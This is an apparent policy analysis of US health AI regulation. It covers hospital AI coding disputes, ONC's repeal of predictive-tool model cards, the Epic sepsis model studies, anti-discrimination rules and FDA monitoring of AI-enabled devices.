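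Insurers also say they already review denials the way the AHA wants. Dozens of them announced a voluntary commitment with the Trump administration in June 2025, affirming that medical professionals would continue to review all denials made on clinical grounds. They also promised to answer at least 80 percent of complete electronic prior authorization requests immediately in 2027. *AHIP's Jeanette Thornton on Prior Authorization Reform, Midterms* (Thornton, 2026) describes a plan that insurers' trade groups added in April 2026 to standardize electronic requests for most medical services. Thornton works for AHIP, the insurers' main trade association.

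If insurers already have professionals review every clinical refusal, a law requiring it should add little burden. A law would also bind the companies that don't volunteer. In July, Sausser and Rayasam (2026) reported in *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* that some insurers had declined to sign an updated version of the pledge.

### The dispute over hospitals' AI-assisted coding

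Insurers also complain about hospitals' AI. Hospitals describe each patient's illness with diagnosis codes, and insurers often pay more for more serious diagnoses. AI can search a patient's record for conditions that a doctor or billing clerk overlooked. The more complete bill is accurate if the patient had the condition, but if the software exaggerates the illness, which is called upcoding, the insurer pays for care the patient didn't need.

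In March 2026, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents a group of large insurers, published *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*. The report concludes that hospitals increasingly record admissions as complex without recording the additional care that complex patients normally receive. The association estimated that hospitals' more aggressive use of AI in coding may be linked to about $663 million of inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending. HFMA's *Payer study* (2026) reports that the combined $2.3 billion covers three years. That is well under 1 percent of what private insurers paid hospitals in that time.

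Inpatient costs per member rose by about 9 percent at a subset of Blue Cross plans between 2023 and 2024, and the association attributed about 20 percent of the increase to more intensive coding, HealthLeaders reported. By that estimate, coding added almost 2 percentage points to cost growth.

The association's article *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* gives the example of anemia from blood loss among patients who had given birth. It compares hospitals where this diagnosis grew quickly with other hospitals. In the first group, the share of patients with the diagnosis rose from 3 percent in 2022 to 15 percent in early 2025, while the share receiving transfusions rose only from 0.7 to 0.9 percent. At the other hospitals, the share with the diagnosis rose from 5 to 7 percent and the share receiving transfusions from 0.6 to 1.1 percent.

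It is very unlikely that five times as many women at the first group of hospitals began to bleed heavily. Those hospitals almost certainly changed how they recorded anemia. But doctors treat many milder cases with iron, so the lack of transfusions doesn't prove that the diagnoses were false. The hospitals also started at 3 percent, compared with 5 percent at the others, so they may have been missing some cases in 2022. Missed cases could explain part of the rise, but they are a much weaker explanation for the full rise to 15 percent.

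The evidence that AI caused the change is weaker. The association points out that the trend fits vendors' announcements and hospitals' survey answers about their use of generative AI, but this is only a match in timing. A stronger study would compare each hospital's coding before and after it adopted a particular tool, and have doctors check a sample of records to see whether the patients had the conditions. DHInsights' *Is AI-driven coding fueling a rise in healthcare costs?* (2026) also concludes that the research leaves many questions unanswered.

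The AHA rejects the accusation. On October 5, it published a blog post responding to a Blue Cross Blue Shield Association report on hospitals' use of AI (AHA, 2026). In an August fact sheet, *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026), it had called the claims "unsubstantiated" and said that critics ignored other causes, including an aging population and hospitals' legal duty to code accurately. It also cited changes in the coding system that lead hospitals to report more specific diagnoses. A provider expert quoted by HFMA likewise attributed the increase to more accurate documentation.

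Better documentation plausibly explains part of the trend. Aging is a poor explanation for the anemia figures, which cover women giving birth over about three years. The legal duty to code accurately isn't evidence that hospitals do so, just as the rule requiring clinicians to review denials isn't evidence that insurers' doctors read the files.

The AHA also accused insurers of hypocrisy. It cited a 2025 finding by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage plans. The government pays these plans more when their members appear sicker. The sum is far larger than the Blue Cross estimate for hospitals, though the two figures cover different patients and periods. The commission's finding is a good reason to audit insurers' coding, but it is not evidence about whether hospitals' codes are correct.

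The AHA's standard for insurers would also work for hospitals. A hospital could require a clinician who knows the patient to check any diagnosis that AI adds against the record and confirm it before it goes on the bill. A doctor who accepts 50 suggested codes with one click provides no more protection than an insurer's doctor who denies claims in batches. Insurers could then audit the codes that software suggested, and hospitals could audit the denials that software recommended.

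## Disclosure rules for predictive AI in health records software

Hospitals also depend on AI that they didn't build and can't easily inspect. Much of this AI, including tools that warn that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, comes with their patient records software. Since January 2025, makers of certified records software have had to give hospitals a standard set of facts about each predictive tool they supply. ONC, the HHS office that certifies this software, calls the set a "model card." The AHA cited the requirement in October 2025 as part of the existing framework for AI. Two months later, ONC proposed repealing the requirement, and the repeal takes effect on December 28, 2026.

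### How certification works

ONC has run its certification program since 2010. It writes criteria for what records software must do, such as exporting a patient's record or logging who has opened it, and authorizes private bodies to check products against them. The program is voluntary, but Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96 percent of hospitals and 78 percent of office-based physicians use certified software. Hospitals that don't use it can lose three-quarters of their yearly increase in Medicare payment rates.

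ONC can change the software in almost every US hospital by adding a certification criterion, even though it cannot ban a product. It has no such influence over companies that never seek certification.

### What the model card had to contain

ONC created the model card in a January 2024 rule known as HTI-1, the first in a series titled "Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability." The rule replaced an older criterion for software that supports clinical decisions. ONC (2024) set December 31, 2024, as the last day a records system could qualify under the older criterion.

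The requirement covered tools that "derive relationships from training or example data" and use them to produce a prediction, recommendation or similar output, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). A reminder that only follows a written guideline, such as a prompt for a yearly eye exam for patients with diabetes, didn't count as predictive and needed fewer disclosures. The definition didn't depend on a tool's purpose or level of risk, so it could cover a program that predicts missed appointments as well as one that predicts sepsis.

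A records company had to complete a card for every predictive tool it supplied as part of its product, even if another firm had built it. If a hospital built its own tool and connected it to the records system, the records company only had to provide a place for the hospital to enter the facts. A tool that ran entirely outside certified software needed no card.

A full model card had 31 items, which ONC called "source attributes." The developer had to make them available in plain language to a limited set of users, so a hospital could give its AI committee access without showing the card to every nurse. The rule also required developers to analyze and reduce the risks of their predictive tools and publish a summary of how they did so.

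The table shows a shortened card for an invented sepsis predictor.

| Subject | Entry |
|---|---|
| Developer and funding | Example Records Inc., from its own revenue |
| Output | A risk score from 0 to 100, updated every 15 minutes |
| Intended use | Prompts a nurse to assess an adult inpatient for sepsis; does not replace clinical judgment |
| Uses to avoid | Children, maternity patients, and patients already receiving treatment for sepsis |
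| Training data | 400,000 adult stays at three urban teaching hospitals, 2018–2022 |
| Demographic inputs | Age and sex, but not race or ethnicity |
| Steps to reduce bias | Compared missed cases by race, sex and age before setting the alert threshold |
| External validation | A university tested the tool at two suburban hospitals, where 7% of patients had sepsis |
| Performance in that test | Flagged 70% of patients with sepsis and 15% of patients without it |
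| Fairness in that test | Flagged 72% of White patients with sepsis and 63% of Black patients with sepsis |
| Effect on patients' outcomes | No study available |
| Monitoring and updates | Accuracy review every six months; retraining every year |

A rural hospital's AI committee could learn from this card that the tool's training data came from different kinds of hospitals, that the tool misses more Black patients than White patients, and that nobody has shown that it saves lives. The committee could ask the developer about each of these points before buying the tool.

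It could also estimate how many false alarms to expect. Of every 1,000 patients at the suburban hospitals, 70 had sepsis, and the tool flagged 49 of them. It also flagged about 140 of the 930 patients without sepsis, so roughly one alert in four was correct. If only 2 percent of the rural hospital's patients develop sepsis, the tool would flag 14 of the 20 who have it and 147 who don't. Fewer than one alert in eleven would be correct, and nurses might well start ignoring the alerts.

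That estimate assumes that the tool detects sepsis equally well in both places, which the hospital can check only by testing the tool on its own patients. The card was meant to help with such testing and couldn't replace it. The rule also didn't set a minimum standard of accuracy. A developer could sell a poor tool as long as its card was accurate, and for some items, including external validation, the developer could state that no information was available.

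### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems' sepsis model shows why hospitals might want this information. Epic, the largest US maker of hospital records software, had supplied the model to hundreds of hospitals before Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of it, covering 38,455 hospital stays, in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021.

The researchers measured how often the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. It did so 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance and the 76 to 83 percent Epic had reported. At the alert threshold the researchers used, the model flagged 18 percent of all stays but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. About one flagged patient in eight had the condition. The model caught 183 patients with sepsis whose clinicians had not given them antibiotics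 in time. These patients, 7 percent of those with sepsis, were the ones an alert could have helped most.

Epic objected that the study had not included the tuning hospitals should do before using the model. That is a fair point about the threshold, which hospitals can change, but changing it only trades missed cases for false alarms and doesn't improve how well the model ranks patients. In October 2022, STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now recommended that hospitals train it on their own data first.

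In a second Michigan study, published in 2024, Fahad Kamran and colleagues found that the earlier version of the model looked accurate when they counted predictions from a patient's whole stay. When they counted only predictions made before clinicians had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis, it did about as well as chance. Much of its apparent skill seems to have come from data that reflected what doctors already suspected.

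A model card might not have exposed that flaw. HTI-1's rules on inputs specifically covered demographic and social data, so a card could omit that a model, like Epic's, used doctors' antibiotic orders. But the card would have had to state who had tested the model outside the company and how it performed, or that no such information existed. A hospital that saw no outside testing listed would have had good reason to run its own test before turning on the alerts.

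### How many hospitals test their tools

Many hospitals test predictive tools on their own patients, though often not for bias. In a 2025 *Health Affairs* article, Paige Nong and colleagues analyzed the AHA's 2023 survey of hospital technology and found that 65 percent of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 79 percent got models from their records software company, 61 percent had checked accuracy on local data, and 44 percent had checked for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to do either check.

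ONC's analysis of the 2024 survey gave higher figures, 82 percent for accuracy and 74 percent for bias. Some of the increase may be real, but the two analyses may also have counted partial testing differently. Both rely on hospitals' self-reports, and a hospital can truthfully report an "evaluation" that consists of a few meetings with the vendor.

California found some evidence of this weaker kind of checking. Its attorney general began asking hospitals in August 2022 how they dealt with racial bias in the algorithms they buy. In a letter to HHS opposing the repeal, the California Department of Justice (2026) wrote that many had relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were unbiased. Hospitals generally had little insight into how vendors built their models. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias.

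These hospitals needed better information and people able to use it. Model cards could supply only the information, but hospitals with small budgets probably had the most to gain from a free, standard form, because a large academic center can assign its own data scientists to investigate a sepsis model, as Michigan did.

### ONC's case for repeal

ONC's HTI-5 proposal, published on December 29, 2025, would have removed 34 of the program's 60 criteria and revised seven more. One revision would "fully remove" the model card requirements, according to ONC's fact sheet on the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. Reed Smith reported that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's preference for lighter regulation of AI.

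ONC argued that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the cards, and wrote that it knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had ever opened or changed an entry. This is convincing for bedside care, since a nurse responding to an alert at 3 a.m. won't stop to read about training data. But Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) points out that some commenters told ONC the real readers are the hospital staff who buy tools and oversee their safety. By reading a card once before a purchase, these staff might spare every clinician a bad alert.

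ONC also said that no published research showed the cards had improved how hospitals evaluate or use AI. But the requirement had been in force for less than a year when ONC made the proposal. A hospital can take that long to choose a tool, and researchers would then need time to study the results. Developers could presumably count how often customers opened the cards, and ONC could have asked them for the numbers. The lack of evidence justifies studying the requirement but does little to show that it failed.

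Records companies had a better complaint, which ONC repeated, that they had to disclose facts about their AI while technology companies outside the certification program could sell hospitals similar tools without doing so. This is unfair to the records companies and leaves hospitals with less information about some tools than others. HHS could remove the unfairness by requiring disclosure from both groups or from neither. Requiring it from both would probably take new legal authority, while ONC could drop the existing duty on its own.

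ONC's remaining argument was that lighter requirements would free developers to innovate. The California Department of Justice replied that ONC had considered the burden on developers but overlooked the burden on hospitals, which would have to get the same facts elsewhere. It suggested revising the cards if clinicians found them hard to use. ONC could have cut the 31 items to perhaps ten, covering intended use, training population, outside test results and differences between groups of patients. This would have addressed much of the complaint about burden and kept most of the information a buyer needs.

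### The AHA's letter of February 27

The AHA asked ONC to keep the criterion as it was. Hospitals had told the association that the criterion was "one of the few examples of transparency standards" that gave them information about AI when choosing and installing tools. The AHA called the "black box" nature of algorithms one of the main barriers to adoption and said that facts about a tool's design and testing were critical to trust and patient safety.

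The AHA's evidence is useful because ONC had said that nobody could show the cards were helping. The evidence is thin, since the AHA didn't name a hospital or describe a purchase that a card had changed, but it comes from the customers for whom ONC had created the requirement. The AHA also applauded many of the proposed cuts to the certification program and hoped they would lower software prices, so it wasn't simply trying to preserve the program as it stood. AMIA's *ASTP/ONC HTI-5 Proposed Rule* (2026), a statement from the association of medical informatics professionals, likewise supported reducing burden but warned against removing the AI transparency criteria.

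The AHA also asked ONC to keep all 13 privacy and security criteria for records software, warning that developers might otherwise charge extra for security features as "add-on" services. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* shows that the criteria included encryption and multifactor authentication, which the AHA opposes making mandatory for hospitals.

The AHA's warning about fees also applies to model cards. A developer that no longer has to provide the information can charge for it or offer it only to customers large enough to demand it.

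### What the final rule did

ONC released the final HTI-5 rule on October 26, 2026, almost a year after the AHA's letter to the White House. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress on the rule, lists a publication date of October 28 and an effective date of December 28, with some parts taking effect on January 1, 2027. Until then, the model card requirement formally remains in force.

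*ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that ONC removed 14 of the 60 criteria and revised seven, which leaves 39 unchanged. ONC had "significantly scaled back" its original plan (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*), but it did not scale back the repeal of the model card. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists the provisions that ONC deleted, including the 31 items, the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, and the duty to keep both up to date.

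The AHA therefore got much of what it had asked for, but lost on AI.

| What the AHA asked for in February | What ONC did in October |
|---|---|
| Keep the privacy and security criteria | Kept the core requirements |
| Keep support for an older format for sharing records, which many rural hospitals use | Kept it for several more years |
| Keep the existing definition of "information blocking," the illegal withholding of health data | Postponed its decision |
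| Keep the model card | Removed it |

A large majority of the public comments on the model card opposed removing it, according to Nonalgorithmic. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but repeated that clinicians rarely used the cards, and said the cost of compliance discouraged investment. The AHA does not seem to have published a response to this part of the final rule. The EHR Association (2026), which represents records companies, was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations.

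HHS estimates that the whole rule will save software developers $1.55 billion, with the model card accounting for only part of the savings. Pennic reports that this total is the present value of about $108 million a year, continuing forever, at a discount rate of 7 percent.

Even if developers passed on all their savings to the AHA's nearly 5,000 members, each would save about $22,000 a year, far less than the salary of one analyst who could test predictive tools. Hospitals that start testing tools because of the repeal could easily spend more than they save, although those that never used the cards would lose nothing.

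### The civil rights rule that remains

Hospitals still have a legal duty that depends on the information in the cards. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. A 2024 HHS regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, bars hospitals, insurers and other recipients from discriminating through the tools they use to support patient care decisions. Since May 1, 2025, they have also had to make reasonable efforts to find out which tools use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

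In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the civil rights rule that concerned gender identity but left the provision on decision tools in place. ONC was still relying on the rule a year later. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC justified ending the model card partly by saying that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the civil rights rule.

The civil rights rule binds the hospital, but the developer usually has the information the hospital needs to comply. The hospital must know which protected traits a model uses, whom its training data included, how its accuracy differs between groups, and whether updates change any of this. The model card covered all four subjects. HHS said in 2024 that, when judging whether a hospital's efforts were reasonable, it would consider what information the hospital had received from the developer. A hospital that received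 no information may therefore have an easier legal defense, even though its patients face the same risk.

Checking an algorithm's inputs for protected traits also misses some of the worst cases of bias. A 2019 study in *Science* by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm did not use race, but it predicted each patient's future health costs and treated them as a measure of medical need. Black patients had less access to care and so cost less than equally sick White patients, which led the algorithm to give them lower scores. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients selected for extra help from about 18 percent to 47 percent.

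A hospital that checked only whether race was an input would have cleared this tool. The general ban on discrimination could still apply, but the hospital would first have to discover the problem, either by learning that the model predicted cost rather than illness or by comparing how sick Black and White patients were at the same score. A model card could have helped with both, because it had to describe the tool's output and report measures of fairness.

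Even full compliance with the civil rights rule wouldn't show that a tool works, because the tool could perform equally badly for every group of patients. A sepsis model, for example, could miss two-thirds of cases in each group. The FDA also doesn't review many of the tools in health records systems.

### Getting the facts without the rule

Hospitals can ask for the same facts in their contracts. Nonalgorithmic recommends that they write the 31 items into purchase agreements and require new answers with each update. Developers have already prepared cards for their existing tools, so continuing to share them should take little work. Yesil (2026) reports in *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals* that Epic has promised to keep providing such documents voluntarily. If it does, many hospitals may notice little change at first.

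Contracts will work less well for hospitals with little bargaining power. Replacing a records system costs a large hospital many millions of dollars and disrupts its work for months, so it can't credibly threaten to switch vendors over a missing validation study. A small rural hospital may get only the vendor's standard contract. Epic could also change its mind.

The Coalition for Health AI, an industry group whose members include health systems and technology companies, offers another route to disclosure through its own model card. The California Department of Justice wrote that the coalition had put cards into use at 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente. In a survey of the coalition's members that drew more than 150 responses, about 90 percent rated transparency about AI as important. People who join a group to promote responsible AI are likely to give that answer, and the survey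 didn't test whether they would reject a tool without a card.

In 2026, the Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, introduced a certification for health care organizations' use of AI. Olsen (2026) reported in *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* that the commission's leaders designed it to suit small rural clinics as well as major health systems. Certification could encourage hospitals to set up a proper review process, but it applies to the organization that uses the tool, which would still have to get the facts about the tool from the developer.

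Someone also has to check that the facts developers disclose are true. In 2024, the Texas attorney general reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software for summarizing patients' conditions, after accusing it of misleading claims about the software's accuracy. The company denied wrongdoing. Under HTI-1, a developer that gave false information on a model card risked losing its certification. After December 28, a hospital that receives false information will have to rely on its contract or on consumer protection law.

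Hospitals can reduce this dependence by recording how a tool performs after they install it. Nonalgorithmic gives an example from WISeR, Medicare's test of AI-assisted prior authorization. In Texas, the software approved 62 percent of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved 58 percent of them, bringing the total to 84 percent. Medicare could see how often human review changed the outcome only because someone had kept both results. The figures don't prove that the software was wrong, since its job may have been to pass uncertain cases to a person. A hospital could keep similar records for sepsis alerts, noting which ones clinicians dismissed and which patients later turned out to have sepsis.

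### When overlapping rules become a reason for repeal

In October 2025, the AHA listed ONC's transparency requirements, the FDA's device rules and the civil rights rule among the frameworks that could make separate AI rules redundant. ONC then used similar reasoning to remove the model card, citing the FDA and the civil rights rule.

The three rules overlapped less than this suggests, because the model card gave hospitals information about tools whether or not the FDA had reviewed them. The AHA evidently recognized this, because it asked ONC to keep the card. But it also gave HHS broader advice to avoid redundancy and remove regulatory barriers, which left the department to decide which rules were redundant. Developers and hospitals disagreed about that, and ONC sided with the developers.

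The AHA was consistent in defending an existing rule that it found useful, but its position is harder to maintain now that the rule is being removed. The AHA described the card as one of very few standards that helped hospitals choose AI tools, and HHS has no equivalent requirement to replace it for tools the FDA doesn't review. To get a disclosure rule, the AHA would now have to ask for a new one. ONC could issue a shorter version through another rulemaking, though a later administration could repeal that too. Congress could make the requirement more durable by writing it into the certification statute. It could also extend the requirement to companies outside the certification program, which would address the records companies' complaint about unequal treatment.

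## Monitoring AI-enabled medical devices after they are in use

With the model card gone, the FDA will be the main federal agency that checks whether clinical AI works, but it checks only tools that count as medical devices. It does most of this checking before a company may sell the device. In February the AHA asked HHS for monitoring standards that would apply once hospitals are using a device and become stricter as the risk rises. The AHA had already told the FDA that developers should be responsible for meeting such standards.

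### Which software is a medical device

By law, a product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, treat, mitigate or prevent disease. Software alone can meet this definition. Because the definition depends on intended use, the same language model can be part of a device in one product but not in another.

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition. They include billing and scheduling programs and some "clinical decision support", which gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient. Decision support is exempt only if it meets four conditions:

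- It does not analyze medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It works from medical information of the kind clinicians normally discuss, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
- It advises a health professional, not a patient.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and so does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA loosened its 2022 guidance on these conditions in January 2026. The earlier guidance generally treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation rather than a list of options. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

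| Software | Usual status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Marks possible bleeding on a brain scan | Device | It analyzes a medical image |
| Shows a doctor suitable blood pressure drugs, with the guideline behind each | Exempt | The doctor can check the reasoning |
| Warns that an inpatient may collapse within minutes | Device | The clinician has no time to review the basis |
| Tells a patient whether chest pain needs emergency care | Device | The exemption covers only advice to professionals |
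| Drafts notes from a recorded visit | Not a device | It does clerical work, as long as it adds no diagnosis of its own |

The boundary between medical devices and other software is less clear in practice. The FDA's reasoning about urgent decisions suggests that a sepsis alarm is a device, but Epic supplied its sepsis model without FDA authorization.

### How a device reaches the market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most AI-enabled devices are in the middle one, and their makers use the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through De Novo review, and later products can then show equivalence to it. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the company must show directly that the device is safe and effective. In its December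 2025 comments to the FDA, the AHA counted more than 1,240 AI-enabled devices and said that over 96 percent had come through 510(k).

A company can often get an AI device cleared without trying it in live patient care. Instead, it can run the software on stored scans with known diagnoses and count the errors. According to Medical Device Network, companies evaluate many AI-enabled devices mainly this way or against fixed benchmarks.

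In a 2025 article in *JAMA Network Open*, Windecker and colleagues reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 903 AI-enabled devices and found a clinical performance study for 505 of them, or 56 percent. For another 218, the companies stated in the summaries that they had done no such study. Of the 505 devices with a study, 41 had a prospective one, which follows patients forward in time, and 12 had a randomized trial. Fewer than a third of the studies gave results by sex.

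The summaries may omit some testing, so these figures probably understate how much testing companies did. Testing on stored scans is a reasonable way to measure whether a program can find a tumor, but it can't show whether a busy radiologist will notice the program's mark, or how well the program will work on images from a scanner a hospital buys next year.

### Getting updates approved in advance

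A company that significantly changes a device normally has to make a new submission to the FDA. That rule suits a pacemaker better than a program whose maker wants to retrain it every few months. Since December 2022, the law has allowed a company to include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will test each one, and what risks the changes could create. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA had accepted a few plans as early as 2020, before Congress gave it explicit authority.

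For example, the maker of a program that finds lung nodules might plan to retrain it each year on images from new scanners. The plan could require every new version to find at least 90 percent of the nodules in a sealed test set, with no more false alarms than the previous version. The company would still need a new submission before selling the program for detecting rib fractures.

Such a plan controls what the company does to the software. It won't reveal a problem that begins at the hospital unless the company also promises to collect data from hospitals.

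### What the FDA requires after sale

Manufacturers have to investigate complaints and correct faults. They must also tell the FDA when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one if it happened again. Hospitals have reporting duties too, which the AHA did not mention in December. They must report device-related deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Malfunction reports are optional for hospitals.

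The FDA can require more monitoring for a particular device. In January 2024, it authorized DermaSensor, a handheld tool that helps doctors without dermatology training assess possible skin cancers. It required the company to test the tool further after launch because earlier studies included few melanomas in some demographic groups. The FDA can also order surveillance studies for certain higher-risk devices.

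However, no general rule requires manufacturers to measure an AI device's accuracy at regular intervals. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that, under the FDA's quality rules, a design change after release triggers new verification. But performance can drift without a design change. Earlier draft guidance described clear expectations for performance monitoring, as Yoo and Bailey note in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, but draft guidance isn't binding.

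The reporting system also depends on someone noticing a failure and reporting it. A radiologist who dismisses a false alarm usually moves on to the next scan. If the software misses a small tumor, the patient may learn of it two years later at another hospital, where nobody knows that software analyzed the first scan.

### How accuracy changes when the software doesn't

In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure AI devices' performance in real use. It was concerned about "performance drift". According to 24x7, this can result from factors such as changes in clinical practice. A hospital might replace its scanners or start sending healthier patients for a test. Staff might also begin to trust the software too much and stop looking for what it misses.

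The pandemic caused an abrupt change of this kind. In a separate 2021 study of 24 hospitals, Wong and colleagues reported that the share of patients who triggered an alert from Epic's sepsis model each day rose from 9 to 21 percent in the first weeks of COVID-19, although the model had not changed. Many of these patients were very ill, so some of the extra alerts may have been useful, but nurses had to respond to far more alerts per patient.

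As with the invented sepsis predictor, a device's alerts are correct less often where a disease is rarer, even if the software stays the same. Suppose a device has 90 percent sensitivity, so it flags 90 percent of patients who have a condition, and 90 percent specificity, so it clears 90 percent of those who don't.

| Per 1,000 patients | 10% have the condition | 2% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
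| Patients with the condition | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 90 | 18 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 50% | About 16% |

A specialist clinic might see the first set of results and a community hospital the second. The device would meet its stated accuracy in both places, so the manufacturer could truthfully say nothing was wrong with it. The community hospital might still raise the alert threshold or use the device only on patients with symptoms.

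A real loss of sensitivity is harder to detect. Suppose the community hospital scans 1,000 patients a year, 20 of whom have the condition. The device will miss about two of them if it works as promised, and about four if its sensitivity falls to 80 percent. But a device that works as promised would also miss four or more by chance in about one year out of eight, so the hospital couldn't tell from a single year's results whether sensitivity had fallen. If 50 such hospitals combined their results, they would expect about 100 missed cases from a sound device and 200 from the worse one, a difference too large to be chance.

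The case for pooling data is strong, especially for small hospitals. Even a rural hospital with excellent staff and a generous budget would have too few patients to monitor many devices by itself.

### Recalls and adverse event reports

Branden Lee and colleagues published the most direct evidence on recalls in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025. Of 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorized through November 2024, 60 had been recalled, 182 times in total. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorization. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, with 109 recalls. Publicly traded companies had made about half the devices but accounted for more than 90 percent of the recalls.

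Most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical trial. The researchers suggested that the 510(k) process, which often doesn't require one, may let through devices that fail early. The number of early recalls makes this plausible, since better testing might have caught faults that appeared within months of launch. But most AI devices that were never recalled had no trial either. The count also covers whole products, such as scanners with an AI feature, so an AI model may not have caused every recall.

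A low recall rate wouldn't prove that the other 890 devices work well. In a 2025 article in *npj Digital Medicine*, Boris Babic and colleagues searched the FDA's adverse event database and found 943 reports for a group of 823 AI-enabled devices cleared from 2010 to 2023. Nearly all of the reports involved a handful of devices. The hundreds of others are unlikely to have had no failures in years of use. Clinicians probably didn't notice the failures or didn't report them.

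Reports of device problems seldom make clear whether AI was at fault. In February 2026, Reuters reported on TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. The FDA had received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries before the manufacturer added AI to the system, and at least 100 afterward. The reports are unconfirmed, and more surgeons may have been using the system by then. The AHA's proposal to add AI-specific fields to the report form would help investigators in such cases, although a surgeon may not know whether the algorithm or the camera failed.

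### What the AHA asked the FDA for in December 2025

The AHA asked the FDA to match monitoring to a device's risk. Some devices would need only periodic revalidation by their manufacturers, while others would need continuous surveillance. The monitoring standards would specify how to measure performance, what result should trigger a closer look, and what the developer must tell its customers.

The AHA said that vendors "must be responsible for the ongoing integrity of the tools they sell." Its main reason was the "black box" problem, which it later raised with ONC too. It also warned that rural hospitals and others serving poor or isolated communities may lack the staff for continuing measurement, and said that many of them have not adopted AI tools as a result. It suggested that several federal agencies work together on training, technical help and possibly grants. (How Medicare might pay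 for monitoring is a separate dispute.)

These requests are sensible, and the figures on small hospitals' patient numbers make a stronger case for the last point than the AHA did. But a manufacturer can't measure sensitivity without knowing which patients had the disease, and that information is in hospital records. Developers could pay for the work, design the tests and analyze the results, but hospitals would still have to supply the patient outcomes. The AHA asked the FDA to minimize the burden on users but didn't say which tasks hospitals should accept.

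The AHA also proposed that developers who submit detailed monitoring plans, along with other safeguards, should be able to cover more uses in fewer 510(k) applications. It complained that developers generally have to file several applications when one AI product gains new uses, and that they pass the fees on to hospitals. Under the proposal, hospitals would get new features sooner, but more of the checking would happen after patients had been exposed to them. The proposal makes sense only if developers do the monitoring and the FDA can act quickly on bad results.

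The AHA's request to exclude decision support from monitoring is harder to defend. The AHA argued that the Cures Act already exempts many of these tools, and that hospitals sometimes build one for only six months of use. A formal surveillance program would be excessive for a tool like that. But the exemption assumes that a clinician can review the basis for the software's advice, and the AHA itself supports monitoring vendors because hospitals often can't see how AI reaches its conclusions. A tool that opaque probably shouldn't qualify for the exemption. Exempt tools can also lose accuracy in the same ways as devices, and after December 28 their developers won't have to supply a model card.

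### Device makers, patients and researchers

The FDA received more than 100 comments in response to its 2025 request, MedTech Dive reported. AdvaMed, the main trade group for device makers, said that existing quality rules provide "robust mechanisms" for surveillance after sale. It argued that duplicative or overly specific requirements could harm safety and innovation. AdvaMed has separately stressed that the FDA should remain the only federal regulator of AI-enabled devices.

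The AHA and AdvaMed both want a risk-based approach built on existing frameworks, but they disagree about whether those frameworks have a gap. The evidence favors the AHA, because a complaint system can't detect errors that nobody notices. Still, AdvaMed has a point that one monitoring schedule wouldn't suit every product, since a program that measures bone length on X-rays needs less surveillance than a stroke detector.

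It would be a mistake to exempt all "locked" models from monitoring after sale. These models do not change on their own, but their performance can still change for other reasons. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association, another trade group, suggested that locked models may not need this monitoring. The device in the worked example was locked, and the share of its alerts that were correct fell from 50 to 16 percent because it was used on different patients.

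Patients asked for measures that companies rarely collect. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, wrote that people experience a device's errors as extra visits, extra tests and confusion about why their care changed. A false alert that leads to an unnecessary biopsy might never appear in an adverse event report, because the device's label already says that false alerts sometimes occur.

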